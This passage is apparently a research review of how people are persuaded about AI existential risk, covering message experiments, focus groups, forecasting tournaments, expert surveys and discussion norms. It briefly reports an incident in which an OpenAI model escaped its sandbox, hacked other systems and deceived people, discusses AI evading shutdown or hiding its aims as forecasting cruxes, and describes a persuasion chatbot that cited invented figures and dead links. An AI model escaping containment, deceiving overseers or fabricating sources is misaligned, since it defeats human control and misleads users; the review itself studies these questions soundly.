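Smaller tests of concern have produced higher percentages. *Effective AI Outreach* mentions a pilot study in which people read a three-minute article about superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% were more supportive of federal regulation. In the main AI Impacts poll, only 20% raised their estimate, but that poll measured probability rather than concern. If the pilot asked people to judge their own change, that would also inflate its figures, because agreeing that an article had an effect is easier than giving a different number the second time.

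### Fear, hope and support for regulation

An experiment with 1,200 Americans shows that the best message can depend on the outcome measured. Johanna, a master's student at the University of Oxford, randomly assigned participants to a control group or to read one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk. One article focused on the dangers, another on promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

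| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived existential risk | Highest after the fearful article, then the mixed one, then the hopeful one |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | Higher than the control group after all three; highest after the hopeful one, but not significantly |
| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | Highest after the fearful article |
| Intention to read or talk about AI risk | Slightly higher than the control group after the fearful and hopeful articles |

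The fearful article had its clearest effect at the ends of the scale. Among its readers, 9% called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. Readers were also a third as likely as the control group to call the risk "extremely low". But they found the fearful article less credible than the hopeful one, and this reduced its effect.

The hopeful article seems to have won slightly more support for regulation because its readers were more likely to believe it and to think regulation would work, not because it made them hopeful. People who felt more fear supported regulation more. If this explanation is right, a speaker who wants support for a law should explain what the law would achieve, and needn't make the danger sound smaller.

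The study used only one article of each kind, so any other difference between them could have produced these results. Johanna also admits testing too many things without firm hypotheses. The comparisons with the control group deserve more trust than the explanations of why the articles had different effects, which depend on emotions and judgements that participants reported afterwards.

### What would make people act?

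People can support a pause in a survey without doing anything about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The team are campaigners looking for the message that best mobilises the public to demand policies that reduce AI risks, including the risk of extinction. The lead author works for the Seismic Foundation.

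They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages from the 18, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. A message scores high if participants often picked it as the most compelling and rarely as the least.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children also did well, and all three had very similar scores. Existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

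This method measures which messages people prefer, but a message can lose every comparison and still be effective. For example, someone who would sign petitions about both jobs and extinction, but cares a little more about jobs, will pick the jobs message whenever the two appear together. The test had no control group and gave nobody the chance to sign anything, so it can't show how many people any message would mobilise.

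It does show which theme a campaign should choose if it has room for only one, at least in October 2025. Other research supports this. When Americans who disagreed with the 2023 statement on extinction risk were asked why, 36% said that other problems were more important, which was the most common reason. Only 23% said that AI wouldn't cause extinction. A message that makes extinction seem more likely does little to answer the first group's objection.

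Trippenbach and colleagues suggest the result was weak because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Their message test didn't examine any of these explanations. The claim about death also fits poorly with Johanna's experiment, where the most frightening article raised perceived risk and support for a pause more than the others did.

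Even the message about jobs, which people found most compelling, may not lead to political action. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was their own responsibility to retrain. Someone who finds the message compelling might therefore respond by signing up for a course. Similarly, in experiments on other topics, AI persuaders raised petition signing by about 20 percentage points, but their effects on attitudes didn't predict their effects on behaviour.

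### After a real incident

What people find plausible can change faster than campaigners can test messages. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups held in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. In the first round, participants heard that catastrophic risks were worth worrying about because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

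Between the rounds, details emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped the "sandbox" meant to contain it, hacked others and used deception. The second script told this story instead of quoting the executives. Most participants hadn't heard it, and many were horrified. Engagious reported that catastrophic risks had seemed like conjecture in the first round but now seemed real.

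That fits the AI Impacts poll, where expert opinion did worst, and the experiment with identifiable victims. But the focus groups are weak evidence of how large the effect was. Engagious gives no figures for it, and the second script had other changes too, such as an acknowledgment that AI risk sounds like science fiction. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing.

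In the first round, participants also supported six policies, including compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for AI systems, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaigner mobilising support for those policies may therefore not need to change anyone's p(doom). Engagious still recommends a script that begins with jobs and harm to children, moves to the Hugging Face incident and then catastrophic risks, and ends with specific rules.

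Public opinion has also changed since the earlier tests. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. An article that worried liberals in 2023 would now reach many who are already worried.

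### A chatbot that argues about AI risk

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomised experiment in which an AI system argues with people about AI existential risk. The closest experiments are on other subjects, such as conspiracy theories in *Just the facts*.

*We’ve automated x-risk-pilling people* (MikhailSamin, 2025) introduced a chatbot that tries to persuade people about AI risk by answering objections to the claim that AI is likely to kill everyone. After a message, the bot asks users how helpful it was, on a scale from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". The first 24 ratings had a median of 5 and an average of 4.46. The post doesn't give the scale's range, but MikhailSamin and a commenter both mention scores out of 10, which would put the typical rating in the middle.

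These ratings are very weak evidence about persuasion. A reply can be helpful without changing anyone's mind, and people who gave up on the bot probably didn't rate it. At least one person gave it zero because they were already convinced, while some AI safety researchers, who were presumably convinced too, rated it well. Mikhail Samin acknowledges that the raters may not be representative. When Samin announced the bot on the forum LessWrong, a commenter with experience of such surveys suggested asking users to list possible causes of extinction before and after the conversation. That would be better than the helpfulness scale, but it would still need a control group.

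Another LessWrong user told the bot that building superintelligence was like playing Russian roulette with five of the six chambers loaded, and that people should stop. The bot kept trying to convince the user that all six were loaded. The user already wanted development to stop, which is presumably what the bot's makers want, so winning the argument would have done little beyond raising the user's p(doom).

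The sharpest dispute was about the bot's accuracy. A user called titotal reported that every link in one of its answers was dead, and that it had attributed a 69% figure and a quotation to a real paper that contained neither. titotal called it a "lying propaganda bot". MikhailSamin replied that a notice on the page warns about invented links, that most conversations are about arguments, not surveys, and that the bot had also said most machine learning researchers don't think AI is more likely than not to kill everyone.

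The reply is fair about the intentions behind the bot, but a reader who believes the 69% figure is misled even if nobody meant to mislead them. Another commenter asked whether the same method could persuade people that vaccines are dangerous. MikhailSamin said the bot works because its arguments are valid, but keeps its instructions private, partly out of concern that someone could change them to argue for anything.

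## Do researchers, forecasters and lawmakers change their minds about AI risk?

In the two largest efforts to bring together experts who disagreed about AI risk, participants argued for months under good conditions and finished almost as far apart as they began.

### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 169 people estimated the chances of disasters involving AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Some were experts on these dangers, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. As *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains, participants went through four stages of discussion. The format gave them a reason to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's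 forecasts.

The experts and superforecasters in the tournament did not persuade each other much. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. Experts gave higher estimates for every danger they forecast, but the difference was much larger for AI. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years, so different short-term expectations don't explain the gap.

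*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes several critics who blamed the format for the groups' failure to converge. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that two months of discussing them alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough to absorb them. One participant hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. If these critics were right, a longer discussion of AI alone, with better advocates, should have brought the groups closer.

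### Eight weeks on one question

Rosenberg and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 with 22 people. Half were sceptics, mostly superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other half were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, had recommended or approved this second group.

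The participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two summarised each other's views. Moderators ran most of the calls and intervened when forum discussions turned combative. The sceptics had extra reading on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with people who work on it. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

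The table shows their estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as human extinction, or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stays below one million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
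| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' arguments explain little of even the small fall in the concerned group's estimates. Six people lowered theirs. Three said governments or the public were taking AI more seriously, a recent change, as OpenAI had just released GPT-4. Another moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI "takeover", which the definition didn't cover, and one gave no reason. Only one cited what sounds like an argument, about how often other species died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

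Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. In a final survey, each group listed the other side's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what that side had written. Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied with their opponents. Participants had also repeatedly restated each other's views without changing their own estimates much. But the study had no control group, so it can't show what a ruder or shorter exchange would have done.

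Scholars in other fields report more change in their beliefs after working with their opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. These are self-reports, and a scholar may count a small refinement as a shift. But some of these scholars had also run new studies together, while the AI participants had little besides each other's reasoning to consider.

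### What would change their minds?

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for "cruxes", questions with answers by 2030 that would change people's estimates of the risk. A good crux has to be reasonably likely to go either way, and its answer has to matter. A consistent forecaster's estimates obey this rule, where U is an AI catastrophe by 2100 and C is the crux:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(U | not C)

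Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and sees a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI system will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If seeing that happen would raise their estimate to 28%, not seeing it by then must lower the estimate to about 16%. By the same rule, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher.

The best question for bringing the groups together was whether evaluators would find by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown "in the wild". The finding would have to come from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body. The table shows how the answer would affect a typical pair of opponents.

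| | Sceptic's estimate | Concerned person's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time of the study | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap by only about 1 percentage point, or 5%. All of that narrowing comes from the case in which evaluators find nothing and the concerned person lowers their estimate. If evaluators did find the abilities, these two people would end up further apart in percentage points. The median sceptic would react more strongly than the one in the table, going from 0.1% to 1%, but thought there was only a 1% chance of such a finding.

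For each group, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The sceptics would learn most from a rise in superforecasters' estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably assumed that people who reason well must have seen good evidence if they changed their minds, and weren't promising to follow the crowd. How persuasive an argument is may therefore depend on who accepts it as well as on its wording.

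The median person in each group wouldn't change their estimate if American economic growth averaged 4% a year, if AI became a partisan issue, or if the government required companies to test AI systems before deployment, although these are popular talking points. Participants disagreed about what much faster growth would mean. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, ten people would think catastrophe more likely, because AI would be very powerful. Eight would think it less likely, often because such growth would suggest that people had kept AI under control. The other four wouldn't change their estimates.

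### Dates and the burden of proof

The groups agreed on more than their estimates suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of cognitive work. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, of at least one severe outcome from AI in the next thousand years. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being.

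The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics argued that robots would lag behind software, that some important tasks would still need people, and that businesses adopt new technology slowly. Several sceptics still found their own risk estimates alarming. One wrote that a 1% risk "is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

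The groups also started from different assumptions about what needs proving. Sceptics tended to say that many separate things must go wrong before humanity dies out. Concerned participants tended to say that many separate things must go right for it to survive. Suppose there are five such steps and each has a 70% chance. All five happen with a probability of:

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

Someone who counts the steps towards disaster gets a 17% risk of extinction, while someone who counts the steps towards survival gets a 17% chance of survival, and so an 83% risk. Both have done the arithmetic correctly. Being more courteous wouldn't settle which set of steps to count, so they would have to argue about that directly.

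This difference also affects what people accept as evidence. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted demonstrations, while the concerned group thought past experience was a poor guide to something as new as an AI more capable than people. That may help explain why focus groups found catastrophic risks more believable after hearing about a real incident than about executives' warnings.

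### How the forecasts have fared

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

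Over all the resolved questions, the experts, who were the more worried group, were about as accurate as the superforecasters. They did worse on climate technology. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Accuracy also had almost no correlation with people's estimates of existential risk. The results so far give neither side much reason to defer to the other about extinction.

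Superforecasters have raised their estimates of how important AI will be. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale that goes up to 10 and puts electricity at 8. Among people who answered both times, superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06, which cut the gap between them by about half. If AI matches skilled professionals at most non-physical work this century, superforecasters expect that to happen slightly sooner than experts do, with a median year of 2047 compared with 2050.

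In another survey from 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave it a 70% chance and the median expert 62%. None of these questions is about extinction, so they can't show whether the gap on that question has closed as well. But they do show that sceptical forecasters can change their estimates. AI's progress over those nine months is a more likely cause than a better argument, though the surveys didn't test either explanation.

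### Are sceptical AI researchers just uninformed?

Severin Field surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied. People with strong views on AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

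Many of them didn't know the field's basic vocabulary. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The term refers to the idea that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to stay in operation and gather resources. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, though the abstract describes that figure as the share who had heard of it.

People who knew such terms were more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, and that communication should start with the basic concepts.

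The link is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The causation may also run the other way, because people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. The safety researchers, most of whom came from a single fellowship programme, knew the terms and were much more worried than everyone else. In a sample this small, about ten such people could produce much of the correlation, even if learning the terms had never worried anyone.

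Field's reading experiment is a better test of whether information persuades. Participants rated nine statements about AI before and after reading one randomly chosen text.

| Reading | Content |
|---|---|
| Stuart Russell, "Myths and Moonshine" | A leading AI researcher's summary of fears about alignment |
| Bill Joy, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" | An older warning, mostly about other technologies |
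| Leopold Aschenbrenner, "Situational Awareness" | A vivid, emotional scenario set in the near future |
| A *Wired* news story | AI misuse, with no mention of extinction (the baseline) |

Concern rose slightly after the readings, but no reading had a statistically significant effect. Participants found Russell's text the most convincing, but it didn't clearly change their views more than the others did. One participant complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", an objection similar to the one sceptical forecasters made.

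Field takes the weak response as support for the idea that experts hold robust worldviews, but the experiment was too small to show that. Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, or about 22 per text, so even a moderate effect could have gone undetected. The reading also took less than five minutes, which is too short to learn a subject. The sceptical forecasters, who put in a median of 80 hours, are stronger evidence that information alone may not be enough to change minds. None of the ten self-described experts at the Harvard talk raised their estimate, which also supports this, though more weakly.

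The statements in Field's survey came from interviews by Vael Gates, who spoke to around 100 AI experts in 2022. Gates presented standard arguments for existential risk and asked the experts to respond. Field used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 of the interviews and used the most common ones in the survey. They include "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", where AGI means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

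Gates also looked at which introductory texts machine learning researchers find compelling. The researchers preferred technical texts to philosophical ones, especially those written for them by others in their field. This helps in choosing what to send to a researcher who has agreed to read something, but it doesn't show that the text will change their mind.

The answers to Field's survey also show that surveys can easily make opponents seem further apart than they are. Before the reading, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Those people already accept that the risk deserves attention and don't need to be persuaded of it.

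### Briefing lawmakers

Most of what is known about persuading lawmakers comes from the people who lobby them. In 2025, ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published an account of briefing British lawmakers. Like Soares's stories about officials, this first-hand account can show how lawmakers receive a warning about extinction, but it is weak evidence that a briefing changed anyone's beliefs.

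Lawmakers who accept a meeting are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the invitation, and an advocate may remember the encouraging meetings best. A lawmaker may also sign a statement only because colleagues have signed it. A campaign with more meeting requests than it can handle could randomly choose which lawmakers to brief first, then compare the two groups' statements and votes before briefing the rest.

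### Where opposing arguments part ways

People can also disagree because they use different definitions or want different things, in which case new facts may not help. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to measure how often this happens, using what guests said about AI risks on the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to March 2026. They used language models to break each argument into premises and compare optimists with pessimists, including pairs who had never spoken to each other.

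The models sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They also identified "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else. The table compares how often each type was at the root of disagreements about existential risk with how often speakers used it as a premise.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
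|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions make up the small remainder. Speakers cited current facts more than anything else, but disagreed about them much less often than this would suggest. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable but make different predictions, which a list of today's AI incidents wouldn't settle. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for defences to keep up, and expects good AI systems to counter bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks that systems will eventually modify themselves and that humanity won't get a second chance after a failure.

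Arguments about AI companions seem to work differently. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes them, argues that they can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute that, but he prefers real human contact and doubts that an artificial partner can replace it. A better study of loneliness would not resolve their disagreement. Across the podcast, premises about values and definitions caused a larger share of the disagreements about companionship than their number would predict, but this could be due to chance, because only 65 conclusions on the topic were clearly optimistic or pessimistic.

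These percentages depend on how the language models classified each premise, and a forecast about AI is often hard to separate from a belief about causes. Podcast guests also don't need to defend every step of an argument, and about three-quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise that the models had to infer. Two people checked the models' work for a sample of 30 speakers, but a speaker might still reject an inferred premise.

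Koçak and colleagues think that disputes over forecasts and causes can narrow as evidence accumulates, whereas disputes over definitions and values need translation or negotiation. For existential risk, the eight-week study suggests that narrowing could be slow, since its best question would close only about 5% of the gap by 2030. Disagreements over definitions may be quicker to resolve if someone notices them. Speakers left about 40% of their definitions unstated, compared with 9% of their factual claims. For example, two people can argue about whether humans will "control" AI before either mentions that one means being able to switch it off and the other means being able to predict what it will do.

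## What do the findings imply for people who argue about AI risk?

A speaker can win an argument about AI risk and leave the audience with less accurate beliefs. Most advice on persuasion is about winning. A group that wants to reach the right answer needs methods that help people who are right more than people who are wrong, and few features of a conversation do that on their own.

### Methods that favour the truth

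Scott Alexander's *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017) calls a method of persuasion "symmetric" if it works equally well for true and false claims, and "asymmetric" if it works better for true ones. Documentaries are symmetric, because a health agency can make a moving film about a smoker with lung cancer and a tobacco company can make an equally moving one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. Alexander's main example of an asymmetric method is logical debate, because under good conditions the side that is right will have better evidence.

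Suppose a speaker makes 1,000 claims, half of them true. If a method convinces listeners of 60% of the claims, whether true or false, they accept 300 true claims and 300 false ones, so half of their new beliefs are true. If it convinces them of 60% of the true claims but 20% of the false ones, they accept 300 true claims and 100 false ones, so 75% of their new beliefs are true.

| Feature | Does it favour true claims? |
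|---|---|
| Factual claims | Only if someone keeps them accurate |
| Stories | No, since invented or untypical stories can persuade too |
| Courtesy and listening | No, since they make any speaker better liked |
| Insults | No |
| Hedges and probabilities | Only if they match the strength of the evidence |
| Answering objections | Probably, since true claims tend to have better answers |
| Back-and-forth | Probably, if the other person knows enough to object |

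The entry for factual claims comes from the experiments on conspiracy theories. In those experiments, telling an AI system to be accurate weakened its case for the theories much more than its case against them. The other entries are mostly inferences, because few experiments have compared the same method on true and false claims.

Alexander also lists conditions for a productive debate: two people talk directly to each other, both want to be there, each accepts that they might be wrong, no audience cheers them on, and they keep to one subject. He thinks people dismiss debate without having tried it this way. The eight-week study of forecasters who disagreed about AI risk came close to meeting these conditions, and their estimates barely moved. This is consistent with Alexander's view, since he expects debate to work very slowly and says that no single moment ever changed his own mind. But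 it suggests that even a good debate may not change an opponent's p(doom) much within two months.

### Saying what you believe and why

In 2023, Duncan Sabien and Rob Bensinger each published a list of discussion norms on the forum LessWrong. Sabien's *Basics of Rationalist Discourse* has ten main guidelines. He asks people not to say plainly false things, to separate what they observed from what they inferred, to say how confident they are, and to let others reword a point that came out badly. Bensinger's *Elements of Rationalist Discourse* covers much of the same ground, but he also asks people not to win arguments by methods that work equally well whether they are right or wrong.

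Sabien arrived at the guidelines by listing 13 admired communicators, including Nate Soares, and writing down what made them stand out. That is a reasonable way to describe a style, but it can't show that the style leads to true beliefs, because Sabien chose the communicators by impression and didn't measure how often they were right.

Experiments support some of the guidelines. Hedging the data hurts an argument more than hedging the interpretation, so separating observation from inference probably helps persuasion as well as honesty. Stating confidence as a number also seems fairly safe. Sabien recommends numbers partly because vague phrases hide disagreement. In one group that had agreed there was "a very real chance" of something, one member meant 20% and another 80%.

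However, honestly stating doubt can put a speaker at a disadvantage. Recommendations that sounded certain had a small advantage over uncertain ones, and Sabien expects many listeners to side with a confident speaker who is wrong. Following the guideline therefore means giving up an advantage that opponents may keep.

Muehlhauser (2017) wrote a guide to "reasoning transparency" for the foundation Open Philanthropy. The aim is to help readers judge how much an analysis should change their minds. Muehlhauser advises writers to open with a summary that links to the details, show which considerations matter most, and say how confident they are in each major claim and what supports it.

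How confident someone is in a claim doesn't show how much support they have for it. Someone might put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% after studying the experiments for a year or after a single conversation. Muehlhauser therefore suggests that writers say when they are relying on a vague impression or a quick skim of a study, or when they haven't checked a claim.

Muehlhauser presents the tips as things that seem to work in his experience, not as tested results. They have some indirect support. When researchers reworded a language model's explanations to reflect its internal confidence, users became better at judging which answers to believe. This is a rare case of wording helping people tell right answers from wrong ones, but the questions, unlike forecasts of extinction, had known answers.

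Full transparency also takes a lot of work. Muehlhauser's extreme example is a review of a malaria charity with 125 endnotes, and he thinks that level of detail would be more trouble than it is worth for most analysts. Open Philanthropy has said that it does not consider explaining nearly all of its thinking in public an appropriate goal. A forum commenter can be more transparent with much less work, for example by writing "I haven't read the study, but".

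### Treating the other person well

In its rules, ChangeMyView asks people to disagree without being rude. Bensinger also favours civility and forgiveness, and wants people to reward opponents for changing their minds. He suggests paraphrasing an opposing view and checking whether its holders would accept the paraphrase.

Experiments suggest that courtesy makes people better liked, but they mostly contradict the idea that it changes opinions. There is no evidence on whether these norms make a group's beliefs more accurate. Nobody has randomly assigned people who disagree about questions with known answers to argue with or without ChangeMyView's rules, then counted how many in each group ended up right.

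*“Rationalist Discourse” Is Like “Physicist Motors”* objects to both LessWrong lists on more general grounds. The laws of physics apply to every motor, so it would be odd to call some of them "physicist motors". Likewise, the laws of probability govern any conversation that accomplishes something, whether or not it follows a list. In *rationalist discourse is like physicist motors*, a reader replies that the comparison fails because every motor obeys physics but not every conversation leads people towards true beliefs. The reader also rates trials and formal debates lower than the post does as ways of finding the truth.

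The reply is right that some conversations are better than others, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. People who argue for assigned sides break several of the guidelines but might still reach the truth. A commenter reviewing Bensinger's list similarly called it healthy for two people to take opposing sides. In the political chatbot experiment, people who defended their own view softened it about as much when the chatbot debated to win as when it looked for common ground.

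### Looking for a double crux

Double crux is a technique from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. Two people who disagree about a claim, A, look for another claim, B, that they disagree about and that would change either person's mind about A. In CFAR's example, A is that schools should require uniforms, and B is that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes. Both people will support uniforms if B is true and oppose them if it is false.

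To find B, the two people first define their terms and pick a specific case. Each then lists the claims that would change their mind, and they compare lists. When they find a shared claim, they imagine it turning out true and then false, to check that their opinions would change. If B is too vague to investigate, they look for a more concrete claim that B depends on.

This saves effort because people know their own reasons better than their opponents do. In an ordinary argument, someone may spend ten minutes rebutting a point that the other person never relied on.

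Suppose two people agree that an AI catastrophe has a 30% chance if AI systems learn to hide their aims from their makers, and a 1% chance if they don't. One gives a 70% chance that systems will learn this, and the other gives 5%. Their estimates of the risk are then:

0.70 × 30% + 0.30 × 1% = 21.3%

0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 1% ≈ 2.5%

They are about 19 points apart, but the whole gap will close when they learn whether systems can hide their aims.

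The best question in the eight-week study, about AI systems evading shutdown, was far less useful, because the answer would barely have changed a typical sceptic's view. Most of the disagreement was about what such abilities would lead to, and learning whether they exist can't settle that.

Opinions may also rest on many reasons, none of them decisive on its own. CFAR accepts this, and tells people who have eight reasons, any five of which would be enough, to say so and carry on as best they can. A reader of the handbook says that some people who practised the technique tried to settle whether a surgeon was operating correctly without reading anything about surgery. People who argue about AI could likewise identify the perfect crux and then guess at the answer when they could find it in a published test.

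In *Double Crux*, Sabien describes some preliminary success with the technique but says it "has yet to receive formal study." *Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)* reports that the technique hadn't spread much beyond people close to CFAR. That might be because it is hard to teach in writing, or because outsiders who tried it didn't find it useful.

The technique also requires both people to be willing. CFAR warns that an angry opponent may think a request for their underlying reasons is a trap. It advises asking "What do you see that I don't?" and sharing one's own reasons first.

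Researchers can go further and design a study with their opponents. Alexander gives the example of a dispute over whether corrections backfire by making people cling to false beliefs. Two researchers had reported that they did, two others had found the opposite, and the four then ran a larger study together and found that corrections mostly don't backfire. This worked because a new experiment could answer the question. Such projects are still rare, according to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, and no experiment can directly test whether AI will cause human extinction.

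### Does posting the rules change anything?

J. Nathan Matias ran the best-known experiment on posted norms in 2016, with the moderators of Reddit's science forum. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (2019) describes the published results. For 29 days, a program randomly chose which discussions of journal articles would show the rules at the top. The message said that moderators would remove jokes, abuse and off-topic comments, among other things. It ended, "Our 1,200 moderators encourage respectful discussion," according to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*.

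Without the message, a newcomer's comment had about a 52.5% chance of following the rules. The message raised that chance by about 8 percentage points and increased the number of newcomers' comments by 70%. For every 100 comments from newcomers without the message, moderators would keep about 53 and remove 47. With the message, there would be 170 comments, and moderators would keep about 103 and remove 67. The message therefore adds many acceptable comments to the discussion but also gives moderators more work.

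The published analysis covers 2,190 discussions and leaves out 24 question-and-answer threads with scientists. In an earlier analysis, Matias found that posting the rules in those threads cut newcomers' comments by about 65%, but this check was unplanned and the sample was tiny. The message in those threads was also longer and invited academics to get labels showing their expertise, which may have made others feel unwelcome. Anyone hosting a public discussion with an AI researcher should probably keep the rules short.

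The experiment can't show whether the message made people behave better or attracted better-behaved people. It also counted removed comments of every kind, so some of the improvement may have been a drop in jokes rather than insults.

Later experiments have been less encouraging. In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) put 520 Americans into six private Reddit communities to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks. They reminded people in two of the communities to "stay civil, respectful, and on topic". The reminders had no detectable effect on toxic language, how evenly people took part or political attitudes.

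Two communities are too few for a sensitive test, and toxicity was already low everywhere, at 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Oswald and colleagues didn't penalise anyone for breaking the norms, and they suspect that enforcement would have made a difference. The science forum's message, by contrast, included a notice that moderators would remove bad comments.

They also found that people who never posted were more likely to see the discussion as toxic, but among those who did post, the ones who saw it as toxic posted more. If arguments about AI risk work the same way, the most visible commenters may be those least bothered by hostility, and readers would get a distorted picture of both the people who worry about AI and the people who don't.

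Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024), in *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, tested seven messages on 4,081 Americans before they scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed. The messages included requests to consider what others would do and to let negative emotions cool. None significantly reduced engagement with harmful posts. The message about what others would do raised engagement with the most harmless posts from 1.7 to 2.8 in every 10. But Celadin and colleagues counted angry reactions and comments as engagement, so some people who engaged with a harmful post may have been objecting to it.

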